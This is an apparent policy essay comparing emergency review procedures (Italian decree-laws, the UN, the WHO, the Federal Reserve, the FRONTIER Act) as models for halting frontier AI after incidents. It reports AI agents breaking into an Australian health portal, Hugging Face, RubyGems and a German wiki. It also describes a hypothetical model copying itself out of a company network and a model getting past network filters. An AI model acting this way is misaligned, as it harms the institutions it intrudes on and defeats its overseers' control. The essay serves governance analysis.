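The government remained dominant after the ruling. Cabinets still use decree-laws for much of their program, and often tie conversion to a vote of confidence to deter members of the majority from rejecting it. They have also moved the text of one decree into the law converting another. But parliament must now vote on each measure within a fixed time, which is a large improvement on letting the government reissue decrees endlessly.

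Italy's 60-day limit on emergency decrees had been in force since 1948, but it did little to restrain governments until a court barred them from reissuing expired decrees without new reasons. MIRI's draft treaty also leaves room for reissuing. The Italian court's test could close that loophole, but someone outside the agency would have to judge whether the director's reasons for reissuing a change were really new.

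Treating a failed decree as if it had never been in force would work less well for AI. If a regulator halted a training run for 60 days and parliament then rejected the halt, the company could not recover the lost time and might sue for its costs. Regulators who feared such claims might hesitate to act. Ending a rejected halt on the day of the vote would be simpler.

### One AI emergency under three rules

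Suppose an AI model copies itself out of a company's network on July 10. The head of government halts all large training runs that day, but the legislature is in recess until mid-September.

| Rule | When lawmakers meet | When the halt ends if they do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Texas disaster law | When the executive calls them, or at the next regular session | Whenever the executive stops renewing it |
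| California's wartime rule | When the executive calls them | August 9, unless the executive has called a session by then |
| Italian decree-law | By July 15 | September 8 |

Of the three rules, Texas's is the best at keeping a halt in place but the least likely to get anyone else to examine it. Under California's rule, lawmakers must meet once the executive calls them, but they don't have to decide anything. Italy's rule sets deadlines for both the meeting and the decision, but a needed halt would lapse if parliament were deadlocked on September 8. Anyone who thinks wrongly lifting a halt is much worse than wrongly keeping one might combine Italy's five-day deadline for meeting with a longer deadline for deciding, or allow a single extension.

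These comparisons are least reliable when the reviewer is a small expert board. Legislatures can make laws on almost any subject, so the fight over who sets their agenda is also a fight over taxes, abortion and voting. A board that deals only with AI limits has much less to fight about. It also has less authority than elected lawmakers, who can defy a governor because voters chose them. A government may be able to dismiss board members who refuse to attend.

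Many of the reasons for long recesses do not apply to such a board either. The Flathead Beacon describes the two-year schedule as left over from a time when lawmakers had to cross rangelands to reach the capital. Six experts can meet by video within an hour, and even Wisconsin's legislature held a mostly virtual session in April 2020.

Legislatures have also dealt mainly with subjects that change more slowly than AI. After Hurricane Harvey struck in 2017, Texas lawmakers did not draw on the state's reserve fund for relief until 2019. People suffered from the delay, but the damage lawmakers had to pay for had changed little. Two years after an AI incident, the company involved would probably have replaced the model several times.

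## Who should be able to call an emergency review, and what may it decide?

Even a board that can meet within an hour needs someone with the authority to call it. Rules for emergency reviews must specify which events justify one, who may call it, how soon the reviewers must meet, what they may order and when the order expires. Four existing bodies have made very different choices on these points, and all four have been tested in crises.

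### The UN General Assembly

The UN General Assembly adopted its emergency procedure in November 1950, after the Soviet Union began blocking Security Council action on the Korean War. Five of the Council's members have a veto, but no country has one in the Assembly, which includes every UN member. When a veto keeps the Council from dealing with a threat to peace, the Assembly can take up the matter in an emergency special session. Any nine of the Council's 15 members, or a majority of all UN members, can request a session. It must convene within 24 hours of the request, compared with up to 15 days for an ordinary special session.

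Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022, and vetoed a UN Security Council resolution the next day. On February 27, eleven Council members voted to summon the General Assembly, which opened its session on February 28. On March 2, the Assembly voted 141 to 5 to demand that Russia withdraw. The process took six days, but Russia ignored the demand, because the Assembly could only make recommendations.

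The Assembly usually adjourns these sessions without closing them. Members can ask its president to resume a session without needing nine Council votes or a majority again. This is useful while a crisis is developing, but it also allows an emergency session to stay open indefinitely. A session on Israel's actions in the occupied Palestinian territories opened in April 1997, and members were still resuming it in 2025. An AI board could adjourn in the same way while investigators gather facts about an incident, as long as the rules set a closing date.

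### The World Health Organization

The director-general of the World Health Organization (WHO) decides whether an outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern" after hearing from a committee of outside experts. Countries must notify the WHO within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak might qualify.

The WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on December 31, 2019. Its emergency committee first met on January 22 and 23, 2020, and split about evenly on whether to declare an emergency. Several members thought it was too early because few cases had appeared outside China. The director-general waited, recalled the committee on January 30 and declared an emergency that day. In the week between the two meetings, confirmed cases rose from fewer than 600 to more than 7,800, although some of the increase came from faster testing.

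An independent panel later concluded that the WHO could have declared the emergency at the first meeting. But the panel also found that many governments did little in February, even after the declaration, so the committee's one-week delay probably mattered less than the governments' inaction over the following month.

The committee split partly because the rules allowed only a yes or a no. In January 2020 it asked the WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert. Governments amended the rules in 2024, but they added a higher level instead, called a "pandemic emergency". The amendments took effect in September 2025 for most countries, though the United States had rejected them. A committee with early and ambiguous evidence would still face the yes-or-no choice that divided its members in 2020.

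The WHO's temporary recommendations, for example on travel, expire after three months unless the director-general extends them, so in practice the committee meets again about every three months. The emergency itself has no expiry date, and the one for COVID-19 lasted until May 2023.

The director-general can also act without the committee's agreement. In July 2022, the director-general declared an emergency over mpox even though nine members opposed it and six supported it. This arrangement prevents deadlock, but it relies heavily on one person's judgment.

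### The Federal Reserve

The US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee has eight scheduled meetings a year, and its chair or any three of its members can call another. Stock markets began to fall steeply on February 24, 2020, when the next scheduled meeting was on March 17 and 18. The committee held an unscheduled meeting and cut interest rates by half a percentage point on March 3. On Sunday, March 15, it cut them by another full point, to nearly zero, and canceled the meeting due that week.

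The committee could move so fast because hundreds of economists were already following the economy for it. It also had a simple tool, a target for one interest rate, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York could begin trading to reach that target the next day. Acting on incomplete evidence was less dangerous because the members could reverse a mistake at the next scheduled meeting, in late April.

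An emergency meeting can cause alarm. US stocks fell by almost 3 percent on the day of the first cut, and some investors took the surprise as a sign that the outlook was worse than they had thought. If AI reviewers met only in a crisis, people would read each meeting the same way. Frequent routine meetings would make an extra one less alarming.

### The Convention on Nuclear Safety

Members of the Convention on Nuclear Safety normally meet every three years to examine one another's reports on their power plants. Any member can ask for an extraordinary meeting, but a majority must support the request, and the members then have six months to hold it. They can also agree at a regular meeting to hold an extraordinary one.

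On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant. A regular meeting opened on April 4, but the countries had written their reports the year before, so none of them covered the accident. The members agreed to hold an extraordinary meeting in August 2012, almost 18 months after the disaster.

The long wait gave countries time to test whether their own plants could survive a similar shock, and they did not need permission from the meeting to act. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up a task force within two weeks of the accident and had its report by July 2011. In March 2012, five months before the convention's members met, the commission ordered plant owners to make changes.

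The convention's regular schedule broke down in 2020, when the pandemic led members to postpone a meeting due to open that March. They combined it with the following one in March 2023, six years after the last regular meeting. By video, reviewing dozens of national reports would have been harder than setting an interest rate, but the rules should have included some substitute for meeting in person.

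### Why were some bodies so much faster?

| Body | Who can call a meeting | Event | Decision | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | Nine Security Council members or a majority of UN members | Invasion of Ukraine, February 24, 2022 | Demand for withdrawal, March 2 | 6 days |
| Federal Reserve | The chair or any three committee members | Market fall, February 24, 2020 | First rate cut, March 3 | 8 days |
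| WHO | The director-general | Report of Wuhan cases, December 31, 2019 | Emergency declared, January 30 | 30 days |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | A majority of members | Fukushima accident, March 11, 2011 | Extraordinary meeting, August 2012 | Almost 18 months |

The comparison is rough, because some of these events were much easier to understand than others. Russia's invasion of Ukraine was immediately clear, but the WHO had to investigate whether a new virus spread easily between people.

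The difference in notice periods explains little. The WHO could have called its committee on a day's notice in early January 2020, but the members would have had even less information than they had on January 22. The WHO has a large permanent staff, but it depended on what the Chinese authorities chose to share. The Federal Reserve had both staff and its own stream of data. The nuclear convention relied on reports its members wrote about themselves every three years, while the American regulator had staff at the plants.

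Like the WHO, a board that reviews frontier AI would depend on others to report problems, because most of the evidence is in the companies' own logs. Requiring the board to meet within 24 hours won't help if the company takes months to report what happened.

### The 92 days before Canberra knew

On June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of public models, to research medical spending. The agent had already tried and failed to get private data from another Australian health agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of messages tabled in Australia's parliament.

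| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI recorded it | June 19 to August 12 at the latest | Up to 54 |
| From OpenAI's record until its first email to Australia | August 12 to September 10 | At least 29 |
| From the email until it reached the prime minister's office | September 10 to 19 | 9 |

OpenAI found the breach only when it reviewed billions of its agents' runs. It then emailed an address where the public can report security flaws. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, Katy Gallagher, the responsible minister, admitted that staff checked the inbox only once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. Staff saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived and confirmed the flaw four days after that. Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about it for nine days.

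The direct harm was small. The portal held combined statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. But Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's own systems had also failed to detect the break-in. If the agent had done something worse, Australia would still have depended on OpenAI to discover it and tell the government.

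Other incidents followed a similar pattern. OpenAI took about a week to notice the July break-in at Hugging Face, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'*. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI's agents hijacked a dormant German wiki, and that company officials knew but did not disclose it because they did not consider it a security incident. OpenAI acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a library of shared software, only after outsiders reported it.

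On September 16, OpenAI announced a voluntary process for disclosing unexpected model behavior. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that the company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a little more investigation within 12, but set no fixed timetable for complex ones. The Hugging Face breach would have counted as complex, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The incidents most likely to need an emergency review therefore have no fixed timetable for disclosure.

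OpenAI has good reason to delay publishing such cases, because the details could help attackers exploit a flaw that nobody has fixed yet. But that doesn't justify delaying a confidential report to a government. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report, and conceded that they currently decide for themselves whether to do so, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*.

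Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that Australia plans to penalize companies that do not notify it "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents. A limit in hours would be easier to enforce. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill on frontier AI, would give developers 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident" to the Commerce Department, and 24 hours to tell law enforcement if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Critical incidents include theft of model weights and loss of control of a model. Each day of delay could cost the developer up to $1 million.

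If Australia had such a 72-hour rule, and if the breach had qualified, the government would have learned of it about 26 days sooner. The rule would not have shortened the first 54 days, because the clock starts only when the company learns what happened. Reporting laws therefore need to be paired with a duty to monitor agents as they work. On September 20, an OpenAI alert came 15 minutes after a model got past its network filters, which shows that such monitoring is possible.

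### Coordinated Pausing

A failed safety test can also start an emergency review, before any incident. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed such a scheme for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside experts test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to build biological weapons.
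2. Whenever a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, and does the same with similar models.
3. Other developers learn of the result and pause work on similar models of their own.
4. The developer secures the model, studies why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. The developers resume once they meet certain safety thresholds.

During the pause, developers would also restrict access to similar models already in use and hold back related research, so that nobody could quickly copy the dangerous ability. To limit the cost, they should plan other uses for idle computers in advance and avoid committing to release dates.

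Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. In the loosest, companies pause voluntarily under public pressure. In the others, they sign an agreement, hire the same auditor, or obey a law that requires tests and pauses. A shared auditor could notify all its clients when one client's model fails a test, which might ease the antitrust problem.

The hardest choice is how bad a test result must be to trigger a pause. The threshold should be high, because one failure stops work at several companies. But if it is too high, a dangerous model will pass. The proposal does not specify a threshold or which models count as "similar".

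The events of September 2026 suggest one way to decide what counts as similar. A coordinated pause would have spared OpenAI the competitive disadvantage of its 11-day halt. But the cause was a gap in OpenAI's own network filters, so a pause at Google would have done little for safety unless Google's filters had the same gap. If the cause had been a training method that made models more willing to ignore limits, every company using that method would have had a reason to stop. Other developers should therefore check within a few days whether they share the cause, and pause only if they do or can't tell.

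### The Commerce Secretary's emergency order

The FRONTIER Act would let the US Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a kind listed in the bill, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or a model's escape from its developer's control. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in a House committee.

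The Secretary could issue a provisional order before completing that finding, and could skip advance notice to the company if the danger was too close. Suppose the Secretary serves an order on March 1, 2028:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| March 1 | The order takes effect |
| March 4 | Deadline for sending a copy to Congress |
| March 11 | Last day for the company to request a hearing |
| April 10 | Last day for the Secretary to decide after the hearing, if the company asked on March 11 |
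| April 15 | The provisional order lapses |
| April 12 to July 11 | A final order, if the Secretary issues one on April 12 |

A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal needs a new written finding based on current facts. The Secretary cannot repeat a provisional order unless the facts have materially changed. The Italian court's rule on reissuing decree-laws is similar, but MIRI's draft treaty has no such limit. The Secretary must also state in each order what would end it, and must respond within 14 days if a company asks for it to be lifted.

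These time limits are well designed. The order's reach is a bigger problem, because it applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which apparently excludes most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026. Commerce would have to review the threshold every two years but could only raise it, even though better algorithms are a reason to lower it.

The risk test is also hard to meet. The Medicare breach harmed nobody, so a Secretary would have struggled to justify an order because of it. As a less drastic response, the bill would let Commerce require the largest developers to undergo an extra safety assessment at any time, including after an incident, without first finding that a catastrophe was near. Licensed outside assessors would have to report within seven days if they decided that an earlier favorable assessment no longer held. If they found an imminent catastrophic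 risk, they would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

A separate bill would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security, which could order a company to shut down or limit a model in an emergency such as a loss of control. A company that refused could pay up to $20 million a day, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The bill would also require companies to build the means to shut their models down, which is sensible because they could not otherwise carry out an order. But the department could not stop training, and the bill sets no end date for a shutdown. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that after the Hugging Face breach, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models to Obernolte's bill.

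### Anthropic's three questions

A national order cannot stop work abroad. On June 4, 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* called for a way to slow or temporarily pause frontier development across several countries. Any such mechanism would have to specify what triggers a pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

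Anthropic left its three questions for later discussions with governments, researchers and rivals. GovAI's scheme already contained rough answers, with a failed test as the trigger, a safety threshold for restarting, and an auditor or regulator as a possible judge. The scheme did less to solve Anthropic's main worry, that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* suggests that rival laboratories might check one another.

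Anthropic also wrote that one company could pause immediately, but that this would accomplish much less. The incidents of the following months began before anyone had built the collective system, so OpenAI and Anthropic each paused alone. Even without a way to verify a full pause, the companies could have agreed in June to warn one another of serious incidents. A warning is much easier to arrange than a pause, and it would have let the other companies look for the same fault.

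### False alarms

Suppose companies report 200 incidents a year, of which two point to a serious danger. A sensitive trigger catches 90 percent of the serious cases but also responds to 5 percent of the others. It goes off about 12 times a year, and only 15 percent of the alarms are real. If every alarm stopped training for two weeks, companies would lose about 23 weeks of training a year, mostly because of false alarms.

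A stricter trigger might catch half the serious cases and go off in 0.5 percent of the others. It would go off only twice a year, once for a serious danger, but it would miss another serious danger every year.

This trade-off is much easier to manage if an alarm leads only to a meeting. Reviewers could reasonably meet 12 times a year, look at the evidence for a day or two, and stop work only in the rare cases that justified it. The trigger for a review should therefore be sensitive, but reviewers should apply a strict test before ordering work to stop. GovAI's scheme needs such a high threshold because a failed test leads directly to a pause.

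Reviewers also need options between doing nothing and stopping everything, or they may hesitate as the WHO's committee did. OpenAI's partial restrictions in the summer were an example. The FRONTIER Act would allow similar restrictions, because an order can be limited to certain uses, users or means of access. An emergency board making a quick decision should be able to tighten limits but not loosen them, because loosening can wait for the next scheduled review.

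### When nobody wants to raise the alarm

A false alarm can also make officials slower the next time. The WHO took only days to declare an emergency over swine flu in April 2009, and critics accused it of exaggerating when the disease proved milder than many had feared. Guinea reported an Ebola outbreak in March 2014, but the WHO did not declare an emergency until August 8. Internal emails later obtained by the Associated Press showed officials worrying that a declaration could anger African countries and hurt their economies. The earlier criticism may also have discouraged them from acting early, though nobody can prove that it caused the delay.

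An AI official who halted the country's most valuable company over a false alarm would face heavy criticism, so officials might hesitate to call a review. One remedy is to let several people call one independently. Any three members of the Federal Reserve's committee can call a meeting, whereas governors in Texas could refuse to call the legislature. An AI law could let the head of the national AI safety institute, any two board members, or the outside evaluators at each company call a review. It could also require a meeting within 72 hours of certain reports, such as a model's escape or the theft of its weights.

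Companies have reasons not to report incidents, especially if a report could lead to an immediate halt. They will report more readily if they know that the usual result is a short review and that hiding an incident carries a much larger penalty. A fine of $1 million a day may be too small, because a company that hid an incident for a month would owe about $30 million, while a halt to its main training run could cost far more.

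### When an official wants to misuse it

The opposite danger is that a government uses an emergency power against a company it dislikes, or to help a favored rival. Roll Call reported that in June 2026 the Commerce Department issued export controls that temporarily blocked access to new Anthropic models. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could still use other powers if it gave a different reason, such as competition with China.

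The bill would require written reasons, quick notice to Congress and publication of final orders. But for up to 45 days, no court could block a provisional order except on constitutional grounds. The company could get a hearing, but the Secretary would choose the officer who held it. A company may finish a new internal model every month or two, so 45 days is a long time to wait.

Germany's response to Fukushima shows why the hearing matters. Within days of the accident, authorities ordered the country's oldest reactors to shut down for three months. Courts later found the order against one plant, Biblis, unlawful, partly because officials had not properly heard its owner first. By then parliament had made the closures permanent, so the ruling could not restart the reactors. A provisional halt to a dangerous AI model should take effect immediately, but an independent panel could hear the company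 within a week while the halt stayed in force.

Giving one official sole power to order a stop also creates a risk of inaction. If the Secretary of Commerce refused to act, no other federal official could stop a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The outside assessors would have to refer a serious danger to the Secretary, but the bill sets no deadline for a response. Congress could require the Secretary to issue a written decision within, say, three days of each referral and to send the reasons for any refusal to the committees that receive the orders.
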